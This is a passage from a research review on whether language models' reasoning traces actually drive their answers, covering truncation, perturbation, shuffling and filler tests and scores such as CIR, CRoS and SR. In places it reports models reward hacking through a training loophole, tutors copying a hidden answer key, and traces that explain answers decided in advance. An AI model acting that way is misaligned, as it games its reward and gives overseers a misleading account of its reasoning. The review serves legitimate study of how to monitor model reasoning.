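Shorter traces tended to have lower CIR scores, with a correlation of 0.7 between trace length and CIR for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the Llama model's trace ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format. These words pass a format check but contain nothing that could influence the answer. Yu and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five tasks and got very similar traces.

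The same training gave a different result on the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues conclude that outcome-only training can make a trace more influential when the model needs better working to succeed. The count of 19 out of 40 therefore also depends on the choice of tasks. The model could already partly do the ReasoningGym tasks, so the selection probably favoured tasks that it could learn without relying on written steps.

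A high CIR does not make the reasoning sound. Yu and colleagues print a trace from the trained mathematics model as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. The question asks for the area of the region where |x| ≤ y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, and also gets 4.5.

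### Larger models and longer traces

Yu and colleagues trained small models on one kind of problem at a time, with short traces. Developers train much larger reasoning models on mixtures of tasks, and these models often write thousands of tokens. Truncation tests on these larger models show how much their answers depend on their traces after training, but not how training changed that dependence.

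In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by forcing the model to answer, by applying a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations), and by asking another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had committed to an answer.

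The results depended on how difficult the questions were. On a corrected version of MMLU, forced answers and the probe often predicted the final choice from the start of the trace, long before a reader of the text could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability the probe gave option B stayed above 90%.

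On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers started close to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the forced answers and the reader caught up with the final answer, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA, so even on hard questions its traces lagged somewhat behind the answers it could already give.

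They also ran the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probe could generally identify the final answer earlier in larger models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

This agrees with the size effect in Lanham and colleagues' work, but Yu and colleagues found the lowest CIR in their smallest model. Lanham and colleagues' suspicion about weak models might explain the difference. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write long traces from a much stronger model, while Yu and colleagues' model of the same size had to discover useful reasoning steps through reinforcement learning.

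In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. The table gives the share of traces in which the forced answer never changed, from before the first sentence to the end.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
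|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Mathematics with mostly numeric answers | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of queries, after they filtered out brief reversals. This average combines tool selection, where the trace almost never changed the choice, with mathematics, where it usually did. On three harder sets of questions, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from the 2026 AIME, the answer changed more often, but between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change.

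Reasoning can also change many answers without improving them much. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined EF-32B, a forecasting model. Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other question sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

The pattern that Yu and colleagues found on easy tasks therefore also appears in models up to a hundred times larger than theirs. The trace has little effect on the answer when a model can answer at once, and more effect on harder questions. These later studies did not measure the models before reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether outcome reward weakened the answer's dependence on the trace. DeepSeek-R1's training also included rewards for language and safety, and the distilled models learned from R1's outputs.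 The 19 falls in CIR are direct evidence only about small models trained on puzzles that they could already partly solve.

### What a forced answer leaves open

The model has little or no practice at answering from a partial trace, because in reinforcement learning it answers after finishing the trace. CIR cuts the trace at every token, so a cut can fall in the middle of a word or a calculation.

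Forced answers are also unstable. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's forced answer changed nine times per trace on average, but fewer than two of these changes remained after Datta and colleagues applied their filter. In the smaller distilled models, Boppana and colleagues found that the probe became better at predicting the final answer as the trace went on, while the forced answers did not. They suggest the unfamiliar prompt may be responsible. In that case, a forced answer can miss a conclusion already present in the model's activations, which makes the final answer look more dependent on the later text than it is.

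The error can also go the other way. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may elicit different processing from asking for reasoning. The model also computes after the cut, before answering. A match with the final answer therefore shows that the model could reach that answer from the fragment, but not that it had settled on it before the cut.

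A trace may reach its answer early because the reasoning is efficient and the rest is checking. In the example above, the trace that reaches its answer after eight of ten cut points gets a CIR of 0.34. If training adds thirty more cut points of checking after the same working, CIR falls to 0.09, although the working matters as much as before. This effect could lower CIR in models like the one Wei and colleagues trained, whose traces gained checking text as accuracy rose. It is unlikely to explain the low scores in Yu and colleagues' smallest model, because there the shorter traces had the lower CIR.

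Checking can change an answer even when the model seems sure. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of Python 3 code outputs. The probe was 90% confident in an option that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe moved to another option. But *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports cases in which a model writes out a verification step, ignores it, and gives a wrong answer. A truncation test can also miss the value of a check that finds no error, because the answer stays the same.

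Reading the text before the cut helps separate quick reasoning from an answer that came with no reasoning. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) did this for a method that stops a trace once the answer seems settled. The researchers sorted the shortened traces by hand and counted a stop as perfect only if the model had just reached the right answer for the first time and the steps so far supported it.

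Cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning steps. For search agents such as Search-R1, the text between the question and the answer includes retrieved documents. A cut before the first search removes them, so a changed answer may show only that the model needed the facts they contained. Lanham and colleagues found that even in ordinary traces, the last steps almost always state the final answer, so a model can copy its answer from the end of the trace, whatever the earlier steps contain.

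So a high CIR can come from a trace with no reasoning in it. Suppose a model writes filler in response to a four-option question, picks C at random in its last sentence, and copies C into the answer. If the probability of C is 0.25 at nine cut points and 0.95 at the end, CIR is 0.26, and 18 of Yu and colleagues' tasks ended with a CIR less than half that. The answer depends on only one letter of the trace. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace when they score whether a reader could recover it, but not when they compute CIR.

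Truncation is also a poor way to measure how much each step contributed to the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that an answer may depend on a sentence that the model always writes late in the trace. If the model is forced to answer before that sentence, it will be wrong, however much the earlier steps contributed to the sentence. They instead cut the trace at the sentence being tested and let the model continue reasoning, 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the final answers.

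They compared this resampling with forced answers on 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter distilled model working on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the largest effect with resampling. A plan may not give the model enough to answer at once, but it can determine which calculations follow. Resampling avoids forcing the model to answer from a fragment, but it takes far more computation because each of the 100 continuations is a new trace.

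The question stays in the prompt wherever the trace is cut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. When an early answer matches the final one, the model may know the subject, work out the answer internally, or have found a clue in the prompt. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses truncation to look for reward hacking. Its method, TRACE, forces the model to answer at successive points in the trace and measures how early those answers earn the reward. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics questions with a loophole earned the reward early in its traces, while a model trained without the loophole needed the full trace.

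The score detects hacking only by comparison with a model that does not hack, because a capable model may also answer easy questions early. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) identifies another problem, which affects AI tutors that may have a private answer key in their prompt. If the key is still there when the experimenter forces an early answer, the tutor can copy the answer, and the test measures access to the key instead of the information in the explanation. Hiding the key at that point leaves the tutor with only the question and the part of the explanation before the cut.

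## Corrupting, replacing or reordering the trace

A truncation test removes all the text after the cut, so the answer may change only because the model lost a fact it needed. Perturbation tests keep the trace but alter it, so what we can infer from a changed answer depends on what the alteration leaves intact.

| Alteration | What stays intact | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake into one step | The steps before it | The model builds on the steps it has written |
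| Replace the trace with filler | The number of tokens | The content matters, and extra tokens alone are not enough |
| Reword the trace | The meaning | The exact wording carries information |
| Replace the trace with random reasoning | The question | The answer depends on the content of the trace |
| Shuffle the steps | The content of each step | The order of the steps matters |

### Inserting a mistake

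Lanham and colleagues ran this test on the same assistant and eight tasks they used for early answering. A second model rewrote one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued reasoning from there and then answered. In the question about televisions, the altered sentence gave the share of owners with at least four sets as 20% instead of 24%. The assistant calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. That was not among the options, and it answered 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

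The score is again the area above a curve, this time of how often the answer stays the same after a mistake is added at each point in the trace. It was 0.52 on the algebra problems of AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA and 0.07 on ARC Easy, and the ranking of the eight tasks was almost the same as with early answering. The score was also higher than the early-answering score on every task. Chance may explain part of that difference, because the assistant sampled a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation can reach a different answer even without a mistake.

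Other features of the test lower the score. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have. They also found that when faulty reasoning led to a value that was not among the options, the assistant often picked the closest one. In the television example, 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the assistant had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the whole calculation.

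How often a mistake reaches the answer depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in reasoning by Gemma, Google's family of open models, cut the rest and made the model continue. Changes to the wording reached the answer 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Changes to the numbers reached it 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Jia and Mu also tested the other two combinations of task and type of change. Over 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the type of change for 0.8%. They measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a hard task from a weak model.

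### When the model corrects the mistake

If the answer stays the same after a mistake, the model may have ignored its trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. In the television problem, the assistant could have gone on to write that the question gives 24%, not 20%, and then recalculated 7.2%. The test would have counted this trace as unused, even though the written correction produced the answer.

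A model that catches mistakes in its trace can get the same score as one that often ignores its trace. Suppose one model always takes its answer from its trace but catches 60% of inserted mistakes, while another never catches a mistake but ignores its trace 60% of the time. If every uncaught mistake in a trace that the model uses changes the answer, both models change their answers 40% of the time.

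Reasoning models readily start reasoning again when a trace is missing or damaged. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) deleted the traces of three models on the 2025 AIME and then asked for answers. When the models could write freely, OLMo-3.1-32B still solved 28% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46%. When the prompt ended with a call for an immediate answer, neither solved any. With the trace intact, accuracy was almost the same in both conditions. A test that lets the model keep writing after the damage therefore measures its ability to produce a new trace as well as its use of the old one.

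Forcing an immediate answer removes this problem, but a model can still resist errors in its trace. Chen, Liao and colleagues inserted a false sentence giving 123 as the answer into the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy under forced answering stayed at 91.3%. Removing the trace cut accuracy to 4%, so the model used the trace but not the false sentence, which fitted none of the surrounding calculations.

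Reading the continuation along with the answer helps show whether the model used its written reasoning. If the continuation corrects the mistake and returns to the original value, the model probably did use it. If the continuation carries the mistake through to a wrong value but the model still gives its original answer, that answer didn't come from the written reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues found many cases of this second kind when they gave vision-language models false openings.

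Rewarding the mistake score may also encourage the wrong behaviour. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoS* that models trained with this reward corrected themselves less often.

### Filler and rewording

A trace gives a model more tokens to compute over, which could help even if the text were meaningless. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots, varying in length up to the longest trace for the question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task and lowered it slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

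He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* why filler has limited value. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Filler lets the network do more work in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can handle, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

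He and colleagues replaced the traces of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and of Qwen3-32B, with filler and forced the models to answer. On MATH-500, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving the models at 0.13 to 0.33. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME. Four ways of erasing the content gave accuracies within 0.11 of each other, so the drop probably wasn't caused by one kind of filler confusing the models just by looking strange.

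The same team tested 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained with GRPO, some with a reward for correct answers and some with a random reward. Replacing the traces with filler reduced accuracy in the same way in both groups. On these problems, then, answers still depended on the trace after training with outcome reward, and outcome reward did not cause that dependence.

In a more controlled experiment, He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine 32 rotations drawn from a set of 60 and name the result. The models first learned to write the running result after each rotation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Their final accuracy was 71% to 80% with their traces and 1.4% to 1.9% without the content of the traces, where chance is 1.7%. The answers still depended fully on the traces after this training, in a task where a small network has few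 possible shortcuts.

Rewording a trace tests whether the helpful information lies in the model's choice of words rather than in their meaning. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the opening part of each trace, and the assistant then continued from there. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, so it was less likely to add useful reasoning of its own. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces because a reworded ending would have given away the answer. Accuracy stayed close to accuracy with the original traces on almost all tasks. The result covers one assistant with short traces and does not rule out coded wording in models trained for much longer.

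### Replacing the trace with random reasoning

The broadest case that RLVR strengthens causal use comes from Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*. They divide a response into variables and change one at a time:

- Z is the instruction, including the question.
- T is the thinking block, the long working that a reasoning model writes first. Ordinary models have no T.
- X is the written solution that follows.
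- Y is the answer.

To treat T or X, Fu and colleagues replace it with randomised reasoning. To treat Z, they add a remark that the answer is some value w, where w is wrong. They keep the other variables as they were and record the accuracy of the answer. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the change in accuracy:

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y)

Here E(Y) is the original accuracy, and do(X) means that the experimenter sets X instead of letting the model write it. All the treatments should lower accuracy, so Fu and colleagues set any rise to 0. They then divide the fall by the largest possible fall to get a relative effect, the R-ATE. In their results, the largest possible fall equals the original accuracy, so a drop from 0.9 to 0 and a drop from 0.7 to 0 both count as 100%.

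On multiple-choice questions, the R-ATE understates how much a model's answers depend on the trace, because a model without a useful trace can still guess. With four options, a model with an original accuracy of 80% would still score about 25% by guessing, so its R-ATE would be about 69% even if its answers depended entirely on the trace.

An effect counts as present if McNemar's test, which is based on the questions the model gets right under only one of the two conditions, gives a p-value below 0.01. An effect of either T or X counts as an effect of the reasoning. The pattern of effects for each model and task determines which of four causal structures applies.

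| Structure | Random reasoning changes the answer | A wrong suggestion changes the answer | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer (the ideal case) |
| II. Common cause | No | Yes | The model explains an answer it already favours |
| III. Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| IV. Isolation | No | No | The model recalls a memorised answer |

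The trace causally affects the answer in both the causal chain and the full connection. The two differ in whether the model also gives in to a wrong suggestion.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its thinking block

The table shows DeepSeek-R1's accuracy under each treatment. ProofWriter and FOLIO are sets of logic questions, and the addition problems have nine digits.

| Task | Untouched | Random thinking block | Random written solution | Wrong suggestion in the prompt |
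|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.278 | 0.978 |
| Multiplication | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.652 | 0.982 |
| MATH-500 | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.858 | 0.960 |
| ProofWriter | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.793 | 0.887 |
| FOLIO | 0.799 | 0.784 | 0.637 | 0.794 |
| LogiQA | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.740 | 0.812 |

Randomising the written solution had a significant effect on every task, with an R-ATE of 72.1% on addition and between 8.3% and 34.1% on the others. Randomising the thinking block had no significant effect on any task. Fu and colleagues classify R1 as a causal chain on five tasks and as a full connection on addition, where a wrong suggestion had a small but significant effect.

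The experimenters replaced the thinking block after R1 had already written its solution, so the result does not show that the thinking had no effect on the answer. If R1 worked out a sum while thinking and copied it into the solution, it could still copy the sum from there into the answer. Because the solution was held fixed, the experiment measures the direct effect of the thinking on the answer but leaves out its indirect effect through the solution. To measure both, an experimenter would have to randomise the thinking block and let R1 write a new solution from it.

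The fall to 0.278 also needs careful interpretation. Most answers were wrong even though the thinking block was still there and R1 had presumably worked out the right sum in it. R1's answer evidently follows the text just before it, even when that text contradicts earlier text. But R1 may have done the addition in the thinking block and used the solution only to carry the result to the final answer.

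### Distillation, instruction tuning and RLVR

Fu and colleagues compared ten models on six tasks. The five ordinary models had the ideal structure in 30% of cases, and the five reasoning models had it in 63%. Random reasoning changed the answer in 53% of cases for the ordinary models and 93% for the reasoning models. The two groups differ in size, age and developer, so three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 give a fairer comparison. One was instruction-tuned, one was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the third, QwQ-32B, relied almost entirely on RLVR, according to Fu and colleagues.

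| Model | Main training | Tasks with the ideal structure | Tasks where random reasoning changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

QwQ-32B had the ideal structure more often because wrong suggestions did not sway it. Its answers depended on its reasoning on one fewer task than the other two models' answers did. By this comparison, RLVR made the model harder to mislead but did not make its answers depend on its reasoning more often.

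Distillation raised average accuracy from 0.76 to 0.84 over instruction tuning but barely changed either effect. In a separate comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the average effect of random reasoning was 39.9% for the base model, 32.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 30.1% after further training on human preferences.

### Changes during GRPO

To see what RLVR does over time, Fu and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward to train two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the base model and the instruction-tuned version, on mathematics problems. The R-ATEs below are their figures averaged over the six tasks.

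| Starting model | GRPO steps | Tasks with the ideal structure | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 67.8% | 15.1% |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 62.8% | 11.1% |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 64.9% | 15.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0 | 1 | 61.2% | 7.5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 200 | 2 | 53.0% | 7.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 1,000 | 3 | 63.1% | 12.8% |
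| Instruction-tuned | 2,000 | 4 | 58.7% | 5.5% |

The base model's answers came to depend much more on its reasoning. Most of the increase was in arithmetic, where the effect of random reasoning rose from 5.1% to 97.8% on addition and from 48.0% to 80.4% on multiplication. On the other four tasks, the average effect rose only from 48.5% to 52.8%. The model's answers also became far less sensitive to wrong suggestions, mostly in the first 600 steps.

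For the instruction-tuned model, the number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four, but the average effect of random reasoning fell slightly. On MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, the effect fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. It also fell by 10.7 points on ProofWriter and 12.0 on FOLIO, but a rise from 69.3% to 93.8% on addition offset much of the decline in the average.

The count of ideal structures rose because wrong suggestions stopped having a significant effect on three more tasks. On MATH-500 the effect fell from 13.1% to 0. On LogiQA it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, just enough to become insignificant and change the task's classification from a full connection to a causal chain.

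The evidence for stronger causal use comes mainly from the run that started from the base model. The instruction-tuned run is closer to the mixed results of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who found that CIR fell on 19 of 40 tasks in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The two studies used different training questions and tests, but both suggest that outcome reward has no uniform effect on a model that already writes useful traces.

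Fu and colleagues argue that RLVR works by weakening the model's reliance on superficial features. To measure this reliance, they added one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each MATH-500 problem, such as values for two variables that the problem never uses. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy was initially 39% lower on the altered problems than on the originals, in relative terms, and about 17% lower after 2,000 steps. Across the checkpoints of both runs, a larger reduction in this gap tended to go with more ideal structures (r = −0.68, p = 0.065). This correlation is suggestive at best, because it rests on only eight checkpoints, including the two starting models.

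They also trained one copy of the base model by distillation and another by GRPO, using the same data set. The distilled copy did better on the original problems, and the GRPO copy did better on the altered ones. This is good evidence that RLVR can make a model more robust to distraction, though a model can resist distraction without relying more on its written reasoning.

### Shuffling the steps

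If a model follows its trace from beginning to end to reach the answer, shuffling the trace should greatly reduce its accuracy. Chen, Liao and colleagues shuffled traces from 2025 AIME problems at several scales, each time forcing the model to answer immediately.

| Treatment of the trace | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| Shuffle the lines | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
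| Shuffle all the words | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% |
| Shuffle all the tokens | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Remove the trace | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the lines of the trace barely changed accuracy, but removing the trace reduced it to almost zero. A reordering test alone would have wrongly suggested that the models did not use these traces.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in their four models, where shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. They argue that the model only needs to find the sentence that states the answer, which it can do in one pass whatever their order. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy to its level with an empty trace, even though the answer still appeared by chance as an intact string in 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces.

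Order mattered more for code. On CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems, shuffling the lines cut OLMo's score by 9.6 percentage points, GPT-OSS's by 6.9 and DeepSeek's by 2.5. A program is harder to reassemble from shuffled lines than a whole-number answer is to find in them. Chen, Liao and colleagues summarise the loss from shuffling lines as under half a point across all their tests, which is inconsistent with their CodeElo results.

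Tolerance to shuffling does not seem to come from reinforcement learning. OLMo's pretrained version, which had no instruction tuning, scored 78.7% on AIME traces with shuffled lines and 78.3% on intact ones.

All of these tests shuffle a finished trace. They show that the order of the lines matters little when the model uses the trace to produce its answer, but not whether it mattered when the model wrote the trace. Each line may have depended on the lines before it, just as R1's written solution may have depended on its thinking.

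### Keeping only part of the trace

Some traces mix readable reasoning with text that people cannot follow, which raises the question of whether the readable part alone supports the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues ran a related experiment on GPT-OSS's traces for AIME problems, which were ordinary readable mathematics. They removed all the letters and kept the digits, symbols and spaces, rather than keeping the parts that are easiest to read.

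Accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.0%. Replacing each letter with a block character, which preserves the layout, raised it to 96.0%. So a model can answer from a trace that a person would find almost unreadable. In one example, a clear argument about number bases became a string of equations and stray punctuation.

Hiding only the correct answer wherever it occurred cut accuracy to 73.3%. The model could therefore often recover the answer from the remaining calculations, but it relied on the stated answer for a substantial minority of problems. Hiding the letters as well lowered accuracy to 58.7%, so the words helped when the model could not copy the answer.

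The words may also have helped the model choose which equations to write, and editing the finished trace cannot reveal that. The experiment does not show how models use text that was illegible from the start.

### The CRoS score

Yu, Chen and colleagues object to tests that truncate the trace or insert mistakes, because both change the information in it. A changed answer might then mean that the model missed a clue or picked up a false one, rather than that it relied on the reasoning. For their own score, CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs), they keep all the steps and change only their order.

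Each non-empty line of the trace counts as one step. Write s for the original trace and s̃₁ to s̃_M for M shuffled versions. For any trace, let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer, given the question and that trace. The score is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) · Σ ℓ(s̃_j)

A high score means that shuffling made the original answer less likely. The method uses two shuffled versions of each trace and skips traces with fewer than four steps. It measures how thorough a shuffle is with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal, and the method looks for shuffles with a τ of at most 0.3. For example, the order 3, 1, 4, 2 preserves the order of three pairs and reverses three, so τ is 0 and the shuffle qualifies.

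Suppose the answer is a single token with probability 0.95 after the original trace and 0.70 and 0.80 after the two shuffled traces. The natural logarithms are −0.05, −0.36 and −0.22, so F is −0.05 + 0.29 = 0.24.

To show that the older scores respond to information, Yu, Chen and colleagues added one sentence that reveals the answer, placing it at different positions in a trace and leaving the original steps unchanged. They argue that a good measure should give about the same score wherever the sentence goes.

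| Score | Lowest value | Highest value | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.25 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Added mistakes | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| CRoS | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.7 |

In early answering, the same reasoning steps can get very different scores depending on where the answer first appears. If the sentence stating the answer comes near the start, almost every cut leaves it in place and the model can copy the answer from it, whereas almost every cut removes it if it comes near the end.

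The comparison between the scores is less convincing because they use different scales. Early answering and added mistakes are scored by the fraction of answers that change, from 0 to 1, while CRoS is a difference in log-probability with no upper limit. CRoS varied by only 0.05, but its highest value was 1.7 times its lowest, a larger relative change than for added mistakes. CRoS is also insensitive to position partly by design, since shuffling moves the inserted sentence to a random place wherever it started.

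Whether a measure should ignore where the answer appears in the trace is debatable. If a model states its answer in the first line and never revises it, the later lines probably contribute less than they would if the answer emerged at the end. A lower score in the first case then reflects a real difference in how the answer depends on the trace.

The shuffling results on AIME are a bigger problem for CRoS, because those models needed their traces but did not need the lines in order. CRoS measures probabilities, so it could detect smaller effects than accuracy does, but a score near 0 would still not mean that the model did not use the trace. A high score is also ambiguous, as it is for CIR, because the model may simply copy its answer from the last line of the trace, and shuffling usually moves that line.

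CRoS also calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It therefore shows how much the order of a trace affects that copy's probabilities, and the trained model that wrote the trace may use the trace differently.

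## Traces that a reader can follow and that admit what drove the answer

Truncation and perturbation tests measure how much a model's answer depends on its trace, but not whether a reader can follow the trace or whether it states what drove the answer. A trace can have or lack either property, whether or not it affects the answer.

Anyone can work out 100 from the trace that confirms 25 × 4 by repeated addition, even though editing that trace never changes the model's answer. The trace "multiply first, then subtract the last number" does affect the answer, but a reader can't work out the answer from those words alone.

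Whether a trace discloses an influence on the answer is also separate from whether the trace itself affects the answer. Suppose a professor's remark moves the model from B to C. A trace that contains an argument for C but no mention of the professor may still determine the answer, if the model would go back to B without that argument. Another trace might include a statement that the professor's view settles the matter, but the model would choose C even without that statement, because the remark is still in the prompt.

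### Asking a second model for the answer

Yu and colleagues, who designed CIR, measure sufficiency with a companion score called the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They first delete the model's answer from the trace wherever it occurs word for word. A second model, the verifier, then reads the edited trace twice, once with the question and once without it. Its instructions are to follow the trace exactly, to use no outside knowledge, and to reply that it found no answer if it cannot give one. Write t′ for the edited trace, q for the question and ŷ for the verifier's answer. Then

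SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The rationale is that if the trace is sufficient, the verifier should give the same answer with or without the question. The table applies the formula to three traces for the train journey from 14:50 to 17:15, assuming that the verifier follows its instructions.

| Edited trace | Answer with the question | Answer without the question | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
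| 14:50 to 17:00 is 130 minutes, and 15 more makes (answer deleted) | 145 | 145 | 1 |
| Subtract the departure time from the arrival time | 145 | None | 0 |
| 14:50 to 17:15 is 2 hours 15 minutes, which makes 135 | 135 | 135 | 1 |

The trace in the last row comes from the contradictory rollout, in which the model answered 145. It scores 1 because the formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. An empty trace would also score 1 if the verifier found no answer either time. But Yu and colleagues got scores near 0 on tasks with vague traces, so either they did not count two missing answers as agreement, or the verifier solved the problem itself when it had the question.

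Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score 1 without containing every step. SR also doesn't test whether the steps are right. The trace that mistakes a square for a triangle and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 would lead a verifier to 4.5 whether or not the verifier saw the question. A low score is more informative because it means the trace gives a reader little to follow.

A trace can also get a high score by restating the question. If a trace consists only of "The task is to work out 17 × 24 − 8", the verifier effectively has the question both times and can answer 400 both times. Yu and colleagues were concerned that a model rewarded for SR would learn to do this, so they added a stricter score, SR−, for which they also remove paraphrases of the question from the trace. But honest working often repeats parts of the question, and an aggressive edit could remove details it needs,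 such as the time 14:50 in the sound train trace.

The main results use the permissive score. Restating the question can only make that score too high, so it cannot explain the low scores.

### Sufficiency before and after outcome-only training

In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SR fell on 17 of the 40 puzzle tasks. Tasks that began with clear traces tended to keep them, with a correlation of 0.62 between initial and final SR. Gains in accuracy correlated much more closely with gains in SR (0.57, p = 0.0001) than with gains in CIR. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less than 50 percentage points. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 points and SR rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

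The trace term could explain the correlation of 0.57 if explicit working led to right answers more often, but the scoring method could also produce some of it. Suppose the verifier, when it has the question, ignores its instructions and solves the problem correctly by itself, while its answer without the question still follows the trace. The two answers then agree when the trace leads to the right answer and disagree when it leads to a wrong one, so SR would rise with the model's accuracy even if the traces became no clearer.

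The verifier was GPT-4o-mini. When Yu and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1-mini, the changes in SR on each task were almost the same (r = 0.97), so the result is not peculiar to one verifier. But both are small models from the same company, and they could share a tendency to solve the problem themselves.

The pattern also varies with model size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SR ended low on most tasks, and shorter traces tended to have lower SR (correlation 0.59). In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally improved during training, but SR's correlation with performance was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

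### Planting a hint

Sufficiency concerns the steps that are in the trace. To measure disclosure, a researcher has to know about an influence that might be missing from it, and the usual method is to plant one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out a typical version of this hint test:
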